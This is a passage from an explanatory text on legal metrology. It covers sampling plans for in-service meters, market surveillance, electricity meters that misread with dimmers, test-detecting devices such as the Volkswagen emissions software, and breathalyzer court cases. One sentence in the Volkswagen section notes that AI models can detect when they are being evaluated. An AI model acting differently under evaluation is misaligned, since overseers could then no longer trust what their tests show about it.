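The Czech Republic collected such data on water meters in 2003 and 2004. Utilities took meters out of the pipes, and laboratories tested them uncleaned at three flow rates. An annex to D 16 gives these results for one type and size of meter in two regional networks:

| Network | Age | Meters tested | Outside the limits at one or more flow rates | Outside the limits at all three |
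|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 50 | 18% | 0% |
| A | 3 years | 50 | 20% | 0% |
| A | 5 years | 50 | 24% | 0% |
| A | 6 years | 50 | 24% | 0% |
| B | 2 years | 186 | 53% | 4% |
| B | 4 years | 120 | 76% | 20% |
| B | 6 years | 190 | 65% | 42% |

A meter's chance of failing depended more on where it had been installed than on its age. Meters were more than twice as likely to fail after two years in network B as after six years in network A. OIML attributes such differences to the pipes and the water. A single national interval between checks for this type of meter would be too long for one region or needlessly short for the other.

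The percentages overstate how many meters were illegal, because the laboratories applied the verification limits instead of the in-service limits. Each row describes different meters, so the fall from 76% to 65% in network B doesn't mean that meters recovered. The share that failed at all three flow rates kept rising. OIML wanted larger batches before drawing firm conclusions.

### Testing a sample of household meters

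Removing every household meter for a test is expensive, and most meters pass. Utilities can instead test a random sample shortly before the batch's verification expires and keep the whole batch in service if the sample passes. OIML G 20, *Surveillance of utility meters in service on the basis of sampling inspections* (2017), offers a model for countries without their own rules.

The batch must be uniform, or the sample would reveal little about the rest. Its meters must share a manufacturer, type, accuracy class and approval number, and their years of production or last verification may differ by at most one. Water meters must also have worked with water of comparable quality, which fits the Czech results. Every meter must have the same chance of selection, and nobody may repair or adjust a chosen meter before the test. A utility may replace damaged or untraceable meters with spares, but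 only up to 6% of the sample, or three in a sample of 50. If more need replacing, the application fails, because having that many damaged or missing meters is itself a problem.

For a batch of up to 1,200 meters, the laboratory tests 50. The batch passes with no failures or one, and fails with two or more. If a share *p* of the meters is bad, the probability of passing is the chance of drawing no bad meters plus the chance of drawing exactly one:

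P(pass) = (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ + 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹

With 5% bad meters, this is 0.077 + 0.202, or about 28%. With 1% bad, it is 0.605 + 0.306, or about 91%. The formula treats the draws as independent, which is nearly true when the batch is much larger than the sample.

| Bad meters in the batch | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 3% |

A pass is therefore good evidence that a batch isn't very bad, but weak evidence that it is excellent. The plan is designed to accept a batch with 8% bad meters no more than about one time in ten. The utility that owns the meters bears the opposite risk. If only 12 of its 1,200 meters were bad, it would still have to replace all of them about one time in eleven.

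A larger sample mainly protects the owner. For batches of 10,001 to 35,000 meters, the laboratory tests 200 and allows ten failures. A batch with 8% bad meters would pass about 7% of the time, much as with the smaller sample, but one with 5% bad meters would pass about 58% of the time. OIML lets the utility choose this larger plan for a small batch too, provided it does so before sampling starts. The guide calls the 8% figure a "purely political decision" about the level of consumer protection.

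If the batch passes, its verification normally stays valid for another half of the original period, so meters with a ten-year period gain five years. If it fails, the utility must take every meter in the batch out of service before the current period ends, including those that tested well.

Britain's in-service testing scheme judges meters by the average and spread of their errors rather than by the number that fail. The Office for Product Safety & Standards' *In Service Testing (IST) Handbook* (2024) covers household gas and electricity meters in populations of at least 1,201 of one model, normally from one year of manufacture. These meters may stay in service for as long as they comply. Samples of 50 to 200 meters are tested about every three years from manufacture for gas meters and every six for electricity meters.

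For each test point, the office calculates the sample's average error and the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread. It then divides the distance from the average to each error limit by the standard deviation. Both results must be at least *k*, a constant that depends on the sample size.

For a population of 20,000 gas meters with limits of ±3%, the sample is 100 meters and *k* is 1.67. If the average error is +0.8% and the standard deviation is 1.2%, the distance to the upper limit is (3 − 0.8)/1.2 = 1.83 standard deviations, which is more than *k*, so the population passes. If the average rises to +1.1%, the distance falls to 1.58 and the population fails. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 3% of meters are above the limit in the first case and about 6% in the second. The method also lets suppliers see an average drifting towards the limit several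 years before a population fails.

The calculation is less reliable if the errors don't follow a bell curve, and a few broken meters can distort the standard deviation. The office may therefore remove a limited number of extreme results, up to two in a sample of 100. Suppliers may also take their samples from meters already removed from homes, which saves money and avoids disturbing households. But those meters may not be typical of the ones still in use, and OIML's guide requires every meter in the batch to have an equal chance of selection.

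When a population of these newer meters fails for the first time, suppliers test a second sample of the same size in the same year. The Office for Product Safety & Standards discusses the results with those affected before it decides, but there is no formal appeal. Suppliers then normally have two years to replace the meters. Even when a population passes, the supplier must keep each meter within the limits.

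### Rejection, repair and responsibility

A single instrument that fails loses its legal status. The inspector should change its marks and tell the owner why it failed and how to make it legal again. In France, a scale that passes its periodic check carries a green sticker showing the month and year its verification expires. If the scale fails, the verification body puts a red sticker over the green one.

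Repair usually means breaking the seal, and the repairer may then adjust the scale wrongly. D 16 therefore always requires a new verification after repair. Some countries let the repairer apply a temporary stamp, valid for three weeks in OIML's example, so that a shop can use the scale immediately instead of waiting weeks for an official. France also allows repairers with an approved quality system to verify their own repairs. In the British meter scheme, a repaired meter that needs a new seal no longer belongs to its original population.

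The owner's share of the responsibility depends on the national system, and D 16 describes three. In the German model, owners pay for compulsory verification at fixed intervals, so they cannot be held solely responsible when an instrument is wrong. In the American model, officials inspect at public expense, and the owner is solely responsible for the instrument. In the Dutch model, as it stood in 2011, verification was compulsory only after a repair or a broken seal. Inspectors chose their visits according to risk and reached each instrument every four or five years.

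In the United States, NIST describes an official inspection as "a law enforcement function, not a testing service". Owners must make sure that a scale is accurate before they use it and keep it accurate afterwards, even if no inspector comes. Under the German model, too, owners have to use the instrument correctly and leave its seals alone.

Under French law, an owner can receive an administrative fine for using an instrument that does not comply, has missed its periodic verification or has not been verified after a repair. A repairer can receive one for failing to submit a repaired instrument for verification. Courts can impose fines or imprisonment for using a false instrument or giving short measure, and inspectors may confiscate the instrument.

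## What happens when approved instruments fail in real use?

Fining a shopkeeper for an inaccurate scale does little good if the factory delivered it that way and is still making more. In market surveillance, which is aimed at the manufacturer, public authorities check that products already on the market comply with the law. OIML's *Principles of metrological supervision* (D 9, 2004) limits market surveillance to typical, systematic faults, such as the wrong load cell in a whole type of scale. Individual scales and their owners fall under field surveillance, OIML's term for inspections of instruments in use.

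### How authorities find and remove faulty products

Authorities can test only a tiny share of the instruments manufacturers sell. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* (Thiel, 2025) cites an estimate of 345 million instruments a year for Europe under the two directives on measuring instruments. Authorities therefore choose what to test by analysing the market and assessing risks. They also follow up complaints from the public or competitors and failures found at verification.

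Under D 9, authorities should be able to visit factories, shops and warehouses, make random spot checks, demand information, and take or buy samples. The manufacturer selects the specimen for type approval, so taking a scale from a warehouse lets an official examine one the manufacturer did not select. The official checks the scale's marks and certificates and compares it with the approved type, especially the software version and its protection. A laboratory can then repeat some of the type tests. The authority may hire an outside laboratory with no conflict of interest, but it must make the decision itself.

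A few samples are enough to find a fault that affects every unit, such as a part the factory left out of all its scales, because the first one tested can reveal it. If the fault affects only one scale in ten, five randomly chosen scales have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including a faulty one, so the authority would probably miss the fault.

OIML also sets out a model procedure for violations. Where national law allows, inspectors immediately take instruments with severe errors out of service. The authority consults the company, sets a deadline for correction and expects a written report. If the company misses the deadline, the authority has one month to get the products off the market or prohibit their use. It can also halt production, impose fines or notify the police. If too many instruments of one type fail, it can recommend that the approving body withdraw the type's approval.

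Australia's experience suggests that fines alone may not be enough. *Legal metrology compliance and enforcement* (OIML Bulletin, 2023) reports that the standard fine there was 1,565 Australian dollars per offence, which a supermarket chain would hardly notice. Inspections of major chains in 2017 and 2018 found many minor violations. The authority then accepted two enforceable undertakings, formal promises by a company to change how it works. They required accuracy checks, scale inspections, and staff training on subtracting the weight of packaging.

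By December 2020, the pass rate at inspections had risen by up to 42%. The authority credits the undertakings, but it gives no comparison with shops that had not signed one. Shoppers could not have compared the chains because Australian law at the time prohibited the authority from publishing details of violations.

### Products that differ from the approved type

Type approval covers a factory's output only if the products match the approved specimen. In the late 1980s, according to an Australian account that OIML reprints in D 16, the national authority tested 16 load cells intended for weighbridges in a South Pacific country. All had type approval in Australia and elsewhere, but only one performed as well as its approval required, and some reached less than 20% of the required standard.

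Officials found other discrepancies by accident. Some production models lacked the shielding that protected the approved specimen's display from radio interference. Others lacked ferrite beads, small magnetic sleeves that suppress interference on a cable. A scale without these parts can weigh correctly in a shop with little radio interference, so an inspector testing it there with reference weights would pass it.

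In 2001 the Australian government began paying for tests of production instruments. The tests covered only properties that inspectors cannot check in the field. Of just over 80 instruments, 15 had minor failures (errors of up to 1.5 times the limit) and 6 had major failures (larger errors). The limit for the 15 kg scale with 10 kg on it is 5 g, so an error of 7 g would be a minor failure and an error of 8 g a major one.

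About a quarter of the instruments failed, though all were of approved types. Suppliers had volunteered the instruments, and those who expected to fail could have stayed out, so the figure may not represent the whole market. Minor failures carried no penalty, and many suppliers used the results to have the design checked. Suppliers with major failures withdrew their products until the causes had been found and corrected. OIML has since devoted a separate document, D 34, to conformity to type.

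### When the type test leaves something out

A product can match its approved type and still fail in use, because the type test may not include the conditions that cause the failure. According to D 16, investigators held 500 mW walkie-talkies near more than 300 weighbridges and found that 29% were sensitive to them, especially within half a metre, where the radio field was at least 50 V/m. The 1992 edition of R 76 required immunity only up to 3 V/m, and the current edition requires 10 V/m. In some cases the displayed weight changed by one or two tonnes and stayed there while the radio was on, so nothing on the display looked wrong. OIML suspected that poor installation was partly to blame and wanted more data before drawing conclusions.

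Household electricity meters are a better-documented case. In March 2017, the University of Twente in the Netherlands announced that Frank Leferink, Cees Keyer and Anton Melentjev had tested nine electronic meters made between 2004 and 2014. The researchers connected the meters to energy-saving bulbs, LED bulbs, heaters and dimmers, and compared the readings with the electricity these appliances used. Five meters read far too high, by as much as 582%. At that rate, a household would pay for 6.82 kWh for every 1 kWh it used. Two others read about 30% too low. The largest errors came from dimmers combined with energy-saving and LED bulbs.

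Certified electricity meters that met the legal requirements still made errors when exposed to electromagnetic interference. According to EURAMET's *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters*, a project page from the association of European metrology institutes, every type of meter known to have such errors had passed inspection under the Measuring Instruments Directive.

The shape of the current caused the errors. A simple heater draws a current that follows the smooth wave of the mains voltage. A dimmer blocks the current for part of each half-cycle and then switches it on abruptly. The meters that read too high contained a Rogowski coil, a sensor whose output is proportional to how fast the current changes, so the meter has to add up these changes to recover the current. A current that jumps by 6 A in 16 microseconds changes at 375,000 amperes per second, about 200 times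 the steepest slope of an ordinary 50 Hz wave with a peak of 6 A.

Hartman and van den Brom (2023), in *Static electricity meters*, trace the error to a sudden jump in current, which produces a spike too high for the meter's electronics. The electronics cut off the top of the spike, and because the meter reconstructs the current by adding up its changes, it gets the wrong result. The reading is too low if the current jumps before the voltage reaches its peak and too high if it jumps afterward. Like dimmers, a water pump also caused errors, which grew when it ran at lower capacity.

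Leferink estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had potentially inaccurate meters, but this figure does not show how many households paid too much. Industry bodies doubted that any had overpaid. ZVEI's *Messgenauigkeit Smart Meter*, a statement from the German electrical industry association, dismissed the laboratory test as unrealistic and flawed. Smart Energy GB's *Statement on accuracy of smart meters* (2017) relayed British manufacturers' assurance that none of the inaccurate types was part of the national rollout.

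The Dutch grid operators answered in more detail in *Slimme energiemeters in huis correct en nauwkeurig* (2023), a statement by their association, Netbeheer Nederland. They had repeated the experiment with the university and VSL, the Dutch metrology institute, and accepted that the errors were real, but argued that the test conditions hardly ever occur in homes. Throughout 2016 they had invited energy suppliers to pass on complaints about unexplained consumption, and received a few dozen from among more than 8 million households. In all but one case, which was still open, they found another explanation, such as a pond pump, a broken sauna or a new member of the family. The responsible minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that field measurements had found no meter outside the permitted error, but still wanted large errors ruled out, and VSL was to investigate further.

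The operators had a point about the size of the errors. Keyer defended testing 50 bulbs on one dimmer by noting that an average household has 47 bulbs, but few homes have them all on one dimmer. The search for complaints was also weak evidence, because households whose meters read too low had no reason to complain, and those that paid slightly too much might never have noticed. A suspicious customer could order an official test of the meter, but the standard test did not include this kind of current. The meter could therefore pass, and the customer would then have to pay for the test.

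Later work answered the main objection. *Smart meters running backwards* (2021), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes a home where metered consumption dropped below zero while the television was on. According to Hartman and van den Brom, the household had used a constant load of about 250 W and had no equipment that generated electricity. The trouble began when the residents installed a remote-controlled switch with a built-in dimming function. The switch turned the current on well before the voltage peak, and the meter read too low, as expected from the explanation above.

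Finding the problem in one home shows only that it can occur outside a laboratory. In *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, Azpúrua, Pous and colleagues (2021) exposed 16 meters from across Europe to currents recorded from appliances and at the points where electricity enters buildings. The recordings from buildings also caused large errors. The team, including co-author van den Brom (2021), then designed artificial currents that caused similar errors and that laboratories could reproduce in a standard test.

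Researchers had known about the sensitivity since 2015, but the tests took years to change. By 2023, the Netherlands required new meters to work correctly with all the new test currents. In Europe, a meter that passes a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so the standard largely determines what laboratories test. NMi's *Harmonised Standards for Electricity Meters* (2025) reports that the old standard lost this status in February 2023 and that its intended replacements still lacked it in July 2025. BSI's *Electricity metering equipment*, an undated page from the British standards body, proposes an amendment that would add another test current from the European research project. The proposal refers to a text from 2024, so this current was still missing from the standard about nine years after the discovery.

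Kiwa Technology (2026) carried out routine checks on 89 populations of in-service Dutch electricity meters in 2025 for the grid operators. Such checks can find the dimmer problem only if the laboratory uses a current that resembles a dimmer's.

### Products that recognise a test

The meters' failure with dimmers was unintended, but people have rigged some other instruments to perform well in tests. OIML describes a device called a "turbo", which adds false pulses to the signal from an instrument's sensor so that the instrument records more than it delivered. Authorities have found such devices in Czech taximeters and Spanish fuel pumps. The user can switch the device off remotely when an inspector arrives, so OIML considers periodic verification nearly useless against it. Inspectors have a better chance of catching it if they pose as customers, because the user then doesn't know when to switch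 it off.

Volkswagen used software to make its diesel cars behave differently in emissions tests than on the road. New car models need approval for their exhaust emissions, much as scales need type approval. A laboratory puts a specimen on rollers, runs it through a prescribed sequence of speeds that the manufacturer knows in advance, and analyses the exhaust. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to work out whether a test was in progress. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

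In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable analysers to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the limit was achievable for a diesel engine.

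Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. Regulators retested the cars, found that emissions were still too high, and refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

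More market surveillance of the usual kind would not have helped. An authority could have repeated the approval test on a hundred of these cars, and the software would have detected the test every time. The cars also conformed to their type, because the approved specimen carried the same software. To find the fault, somebody had to test the cars in a way that the software did not detect. The same difficulty arises with AI models that can detect when they are being evaluated.

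Europe changed both the test and the checks that follow it. Since September 2017, new types of car have also had to pass an emissions test on public roads. Traffic, weather and route vary within set limits, so a manufacturer can no longer prepare for one known sequence of speeds. This variation also makes the results harder to reproduce, so regulators allowed higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 mg per kilometre. New types could at first emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 mg. In 2020 the factor fell to 1.43, or about 114 mg.

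Since September 2020, a further regulation has required national authorities to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in the previous year, or 50 tests in a country with two million registrations. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Errors that stay within the limits

A fuel pump can legitimately pass every test and still give customers less fuel than they pay for. The maximum permissible error for ordinary fuel is 0.5% at verification, which leaves room for imperfect adjustment. But modern pumps are stable enough for a repairer to treat the limit as a target, setting a pump just inside it in the owner's favour and expecting it to stay there. On a 50-litre purchase, the customer then receives up to a quarter of a litre too little, worth 40 cents at €1.60 a litre. A station that sells 5 million litres a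 year gains up to €40,000.

OIML calls this "soft fraud" and notes that it is legal in most countries. Annex 6 of OIML D 16 describes a major fuel distributor that had its pumps adjusted this way six months after verification, with eighteen months left until the next one. The owner needs a repairer's help because the adjustment is behind a seal.

OIML estimates that a 0.5% error in favour of Czech fuel sellers would cost consumers 300 millionths of the country's GDP each year. This in effect assumes that every pump is set at the limit. Sellers could gain nearly twice as much where pumps have to meet only the wider in-service limit. Developed countries spent only about 40 to 70 millionths of GDP on their national metrology systems.

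Legislators could narrow the limits, but OIML expects this to be slow, because it would require changing an international Recommendation and everyone involved except consumers would probably oppose it. Some countries instead regulate the direction of the error. OIML's example of such a rule allows no bias away from zero and requires whoever adjusts an instrument to bring its errors as close to zero as possible. D 9 likewise asks inspectors to check that errors are spread around zero without bias. The American rule on errors that predominantly favour the user, described in the previous section, has the same purpose.

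A 0.4% error in a single pump proves little, but the pattern of errors across a whole station can be revealing. If each pump's error were equally likely to fall either way, the chance that at least nine out of ten would favour the owner is 11/1,024, or about 1%. Such a pattern still doesn't prove intent, because a repairer who adjusted all ten pumps with the same inaccurate reference measure would produce it by mistake.

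OIML argues that inspectors need to check a pump right after a repairer adjusts it, because a year later the owner can blame wear for an error. It also wants the inspecting body to be free of commercial interests. Private verifiers compete for owners' business, and a favourable setting is worth far more to an owner than a lower fee. The Czech authorities told their inspectors to apply narrower limits whenever a pump was adjusted, but no law backed the instruction, and OIML called the attempt half-hearted.

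## How does a breathalyzer reading become evidence?

A fuel pump set at the edge of its error limit costs a customer 40 cents, but a breath test can lead to a driver losing their licence. Under New Jersey law in 2008, a first offender with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% lost the licence for three months, and one with 0.10% lost it for at least seven. The reading alone was enough to convict. OIML expects a breathalyzer, like a shop scale, to have type approval and regular verification. A court must then decide whether a particular reading proves an offence, which depends on more than the quality of the sensor.

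### From breath to blood

An evidential breath analyser measures the mass of alcohol in a litre of exhaled air. OIML's *Evidential breath analysers* (2021), the current edition of Recommendation R 126, covers instruments whose result can serve as the definitive measurement, but not the simpler screening devices that give police a first indication.

Alcohol passes from the blood into the air deep in the lungs. The first air a person exhales comes from the mouth and throat and has had little contact with that alcohol. As the person keeps exhaling, the alcohol concentration rises and then levels off, so the analyser needs the end of a long breath. Under R 126, the analyser must show an error message if the person exhales less than 1.2 litres, for less than three seconds, or more slowly than 0.1 litres per second.

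The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) describes the Alcotest 7110, a breath analyser made by Draeger with two kinds of sensor. The first sends infrared light through a chamber of breath. Alcohol absorbs some of the light, and the instrument calculates the concentration from the loss. If a given concentration lets 99% of the light through, twice that concentration lets through 0.99², or about 98%. The second sensor is a fuel cell, in which a catalyst makes the alcohol react and produce an electric current. The current rises, then fades, and the area under its curve shows how much alcohol reacted.

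New Jersey law limits the alcohol in a driver's blood, but a breath test is quicker than a blood test and needs no medical staff. The Alcotest therefore converts its breath reading to a blood alcohol level by assuming that a litre of blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as a litre of breath. At that ratio, 0.381 mg per litre of breath corresponds to 800 mg per litre of blood, or 0.08 g per 100 ml, which is the 0.08% limit.

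The true ratio differs between people. Suppose two drivers both have 0.075% alcohol in their blood. If the first driver's ratio is 2,300, the converted reading is about 0.068%. If the second driver's ratio is 1,900, it is about 0.083%, which wrongly puts the driver over the limit. The court accepted the fixed ratio because overwhelming evidence showed that it underestimates blood alcohol in the vast majority of people, but the court acknowledged that it may disadvantage a small number.

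A legislature can avoid converting breath readings to blood values by defining the offence in breath units, as Germany did in 1998. *BGH 4 StR 507/00* (2001), a decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, explains how lawmakers derived a breath limit of 0.25 mg/L from the blood limit of 0.5 g per kilogram, using a blood-to-breath ratio of 2,000. Their expert report put the average ratio at 2,100, so the breath limit is about 5% more lenient than the average ratio would make it. The experts also aimed for a 75% chance that somebody exactly at the blood limit would be below the breath limit.

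A lower court objected that 75% certainty is not enough to convict. The Bundesgerichtshof replied that the breath and blood limits are independent elements of the offence, so a driver with 0.25 mg/L in the breath has broken the law whatever a blood test would have shown. This reasoning works only for an offence that the legislature has defined with a separate breath limit. Germany's more serious crime of driving while unfit still depended on blood alcohol, and the Oberlandesgericht Naumburg (2000), a regional appeal court, found a breath reading of 0.94 mg/L insufficient to prove it. At a blood-to-breath ratio of 2,000, that reading corresponds to about 1.9 g/L, far above the threshold of 1.1 g per kilogram. The court refused to rely on the conversion even though it put the probability that the driver had reached the threshold at 99.63%.

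### What R 126 requires of the instrument

A breathalyzer's maximum permissible error at type approval and initial verification is 0.020 mg/L or 5% of the reference value, whichever is larger. In service, the limit is 1.5 times the initial one, compared with twice the initial limit for scales.

| Alcohol in the test gas | Limit at type approval and initial verification | Limit in service |
|---|---|---|
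| 0.25 mg/L | ±0.020 mg/L | ±0.030 mg/L |
| 0.40 mg/L | ±0.020 mg/L | ±0.030 mg/L |
| 1.00 mg/L | ±0.050 mg/L | ±0.075 mg/L |
| 2.00 mg/L | ±0.100 mg/L | ±0.150 mg/L |

A driver with 0.23 mg/L could get a reading of 0.25 mg/L from an analyser that had just passed verification. The analyser calculates three decimal places but drops the last one from the displayed result, so 0.427 mg/L becomes 0.42. This truncation favours the driver. Testers can see all three places in a test mode.

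Three tests measure drift. Over four hours, the zero reading may move by at most 0.010 mg/L and the reading at 0.40 mg/L by at most 0.015 mg/L. For long-term drift, the laboratory tests the instrument at 0.40 mg/L every two weeks, and the reading may move by at most 0.020 mg/L in six months. An analyser that started without error and kept drifting at the maximum allowed rate would reach the in-service limit after nine months.

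Other substances can also affect the reading. R 126 allows each milligram per litre of an interfering vapour to change the reading by up to 0.2 mg/L for acetone, 0.5 mg/L for carbon monoxide, and 1 mg/L for methanol and isopropanol. An approved analyser may therefore count methanol and isopropanol in full, as if they were drinking alcohol. The body produces acetone during fasting and in uncontrolled diabetes, and 0.10 mg/L of it in a driver's breath could raise the reading by up to 0.02 mg/L. Countries can add further substances to the test.

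Traces of a previous person's breath in the instrument may change the next result by no more than 0.010 mg/L. The radio test runs up to 6 GHz, so it includes the Wi-Fi frequencies that the older Recommendation for scales leaves out. Like a scale, an analyser can also pass a disturbance test by detecting the fault and reacting to it.

### The test sequence

Even an accurate analyser gives a misleading result if the person has just taken a drink, because the mouth still contains alcohol. New Jersey's procedure, as the court described it in Chun, therefore requires the operator to watch the person for twenty minutes before the test. If the person swallows something or regurgitates, the twenty minutes start again.

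The Alcotest first samples the room air to check for chemicals that could interfere. It then heats a solution of known strength and measures the vapour, which should give a blood alcohol reading of 0.10%. The test can continue only if the result is between 0.095% and 0.105%. Another air sample clears the chamber, and the person blows into a new mouthpiece. The instrument clears itself again, locks for two minutes and takes a second breath sample. It then repeats the check with the known solution, so an operator can tell whether it was still accurate after the breath samples.

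The analyser measures each of two breaths with two sensors, giving four readings. Since the court's ruling, each reading must lie within 0.005 percentage points or 5% of their average, whichever is greater. In one of the court's examples, the readings are 0.089%, 0.080%, 0.091% and 0.084%. Their average is 0.086%, so the accepted range is 0.081% to 0.091%. The 0.080% reading falls just outside that range, so the test is invalid, although all four readings are at or above the legal limit. When two breaths disagree, the analyser prompts for a third. If the readings agree, it reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089% becomes 0.08%.

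Germany's procedure is similar. At least twenty minutes must have passed since the last drink, police must monitor the driver for ten minutes before the test, and the two measurements may be no more than five minutes apart.

The Alcotest prints each reading with the instrument's serial number and details of its last calibration. R 126 lets countries choose between printed and stored results. Australia's adaptation, the National Measurement Institute's *NMI R 126-1:2025* (2025), makes data storage compulsory and printing optional.

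### How courts come to presume accuracy

Courts settle the general reliability of a method once, because hearing expert evidence about infrared absorption in every drink-driving case would be impractical. They then ask a short list of questions about each test. The New Jersey Supreme Court took this approach to the older breathalyzer in 1984, according to a retired judge's report that the court appended to its 2018 decision in *State v. Cassidy*. It ruled that judges should accept the device's scientific reliability without fresh proof. Prosecutors still had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the equipment was in proper order and periodically inspected, and that a qualified operator had given the test correctly.

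Legal metrology divides the work in a similar way. The ruling on the method corresponds to type approval, while the three conditions concern the individual instrument and its use. A driver can still dispute whether the conditions were met, but normally cannot dispute the science behind the method.

Massachusetts had a stronger rule, a statute saying that breath test results "shall be admissible" if a certified operator used a certified infrared device. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023), courts admitted the results without question until June 2015. The same court then ruled that defendants were entitled to a hearing on whether the newest technology was reliable.

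Germany's equivalent is the doctrine of the standardised measurement procedure. If police used such a procedure, the judge need not discuss the measurement's accuracy unless there are concrete reasons to doubt it. According to a Bavarian court decision (Gesetze Bayern, 2021), official approval is meant to spare investigators and courts from needing expert evidence in normal cases.

The Bundesgerichtshof had to decide in 2001 whether courts should also allow for the instrument's permitted error. A driver's two readings were 0.42 and 0.41 mg/L, which the Alcotest averaged and rounded up to 0.42. At the time, the threshold for a higher fine and a driving ban was 0.40 mg/L. The trial court subtracted a safety margin of about 0.13 mg/L and applied only the lower penalty. The appeal court in Hamm wanted to subtract the in-service error limit of 7.5% and a further 4% for another measurement effect,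 which would have left 0.37 mg/L.

The Bundesgerichtshof rejected any general deduction from breathalyzer readings. If an analyser has type approval and a current verification, and police have followed the procedure, a court may use the reading as it stands. Lawmakers had already accounted for the safety margins in the blood limits when they set the breath limits, so a second deduction would in effect raise the limits they had chosen. The court also noted that this was a minor offence, for which proceedings are meant to be simple. German courts do, however, normally subtract a tolerance from speed measurements.

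The presumption can be overturned. The court must investigate if there are concrete signs of a measurement error or if the driver alleges them. But a driver who has to identify a specific error needs information about the instrument, and the police or the manufacturer holds most of it. Three American cases show how much can depend on access to that information.

### State v. Chun: the source code

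Twenty drivers in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110 breath analyser in proceedings that reached the state's highest court in 2005. Claims Journal's *N.J. Court Ruling Could Affect 10,000 Drunk Driving Cases* (2007) reported that at least 10,000 cases were held up, some for more than a year. The defendants wanted to examine the source code, which determines how the device turns sensor signals into a result. Draeger, the manufacturer, treated the code as a trade secret and refused. Forensic Research Group's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2010) points out that the state's contract prohibited it from reverse-engineering the device, so the state was poorly placed to check the software itself.

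A retired judge heard evidence for four months without the code and found the Alcotest reliable, subject to changes. Draeger then asked to join the case, and in April 2007 the Supreme Court ordered a review of the code. Each side paid a software company to examine it.

Draeger's own expert found a serious error. The program had reserved memory for four readings, but a third breath brings the total to six, and the fuel cell reading from the second breath was lost. Suppose the three breaths gave these results:

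| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.092% | 0.093% |
| Second | 0.081% | 0.079% |
| Third | 0.082% | 0.083% |

The second and third breaths agree, so the correct result is the lowest of their four readings, 0.079%. This truncates to 0.07%, which is below the limit. The faulty program would skip that reading and use 0.081%, which truncates to 0.08% and is enough to convict. Calibration with known solutions would not reveal the fault, because every individual reading is correct. The court estimated that up to 5% of people tested would ordinarily need a third breath.

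The review also brought out a correction for ageing fuel cells. An old fuel cell reacts more slowly, so the instrument stops measuring before the current has faded and reads too low. If the check with the known solution showed this, the software raised the fuel cell reading by up to a quarter of its difference from the infrared reading. For example, if the infrared reading was 0.084% and the fuel cell reading was 0.080%, the software could raise the fuel cell reading to 0.081%. Draeger had advertised the two measurements as completely independent. Neither company's experts had noticed the correction, which emerged only when Draeger's programmer testified.

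The court found the correction too small to cause an innocent person to be convicted and held that the Alcotest was generally reliable. It relied partly on the instrument's accurate results with known solutions. But it rejected a software change by the state that had doubled the permitted disagreement between readings. That change had also hidden the memory error, because fewer people needed to give a third breath.

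The state had to recheck the pending cases. Prosecutors could no longer use two-breath results outside the narrower range to prove that a driver had exceeded the limit, and they could use three-breath results only after a manual recalculation. The court ordered corrected software, a version number on every printout, public notice of future changes, and calibration every six months instead of every year. It also required prosecutors to give defendants twelve kinds of document about the instrument and its calibration, and to make the operator available for questioning. These safeguards mattered because the court had decided that the printout was not testimony, so the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not apply to it.

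The state was slow to comply. In 2013, the defendants' lawyers argued that it had not revised the software, but the court again upheld the device, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). The version with the memory error was still in use in 2018.

### State v. Cassidy: a skipped calibration step

To calibrate an Alcotest, a state police coordinator heats alcohol solutions of known strength to 34 °C and uses the instrument to measure the vapour. More alcohol evaporates from a warmer solution. A defence expert testified that an undetected error of one degree would put the readings off by 7%, enough to turn 0.075% into 0.080%. New Jersey's protocol therefore required the coordinator to use a thermometer traceable to NIST's standards to confirm that the solution was within 0.2 degrees of 34 °C.

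In 2016 prosecutors charged a coordinator with skipping this step and falsely certifying that he had done it. The charges concerned three instruments, but he had calibrated analysers in five counties, and police had used those to test 20,667 people. One of them, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty solely because of her reading.

The state argued that checking the solution with a traceable thermometer was an extra precaution. Two other temperature probes also checked the solution, and no other state with the Alcotest required a traceable thermometer. But Draeger had made and calibrated both probes, so an error in its laboratory could affect both at once. The scientist who wrote the protocol testified that he had added the thermometer to guard against such an error. The probes' readings were also not traceable.

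The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in November 2018 that results from analysers calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible, though it did not find that any particular reading was wrong. The defence expert accepted that all measurements are uncertain, but without the thermometer nobody could say how uncertain these were. The court ordered the state to notify everyone affected, relaxed the five-year deadline for reopening cases, and cancelled the conviction of Cassidy, who had died by then. It also recommended that coordinators write down the thermometer readings in future, because a signed certificate had not shown whether anyone had taken them.

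### Commonwealth v. Hallinan: the laboratory's conduct

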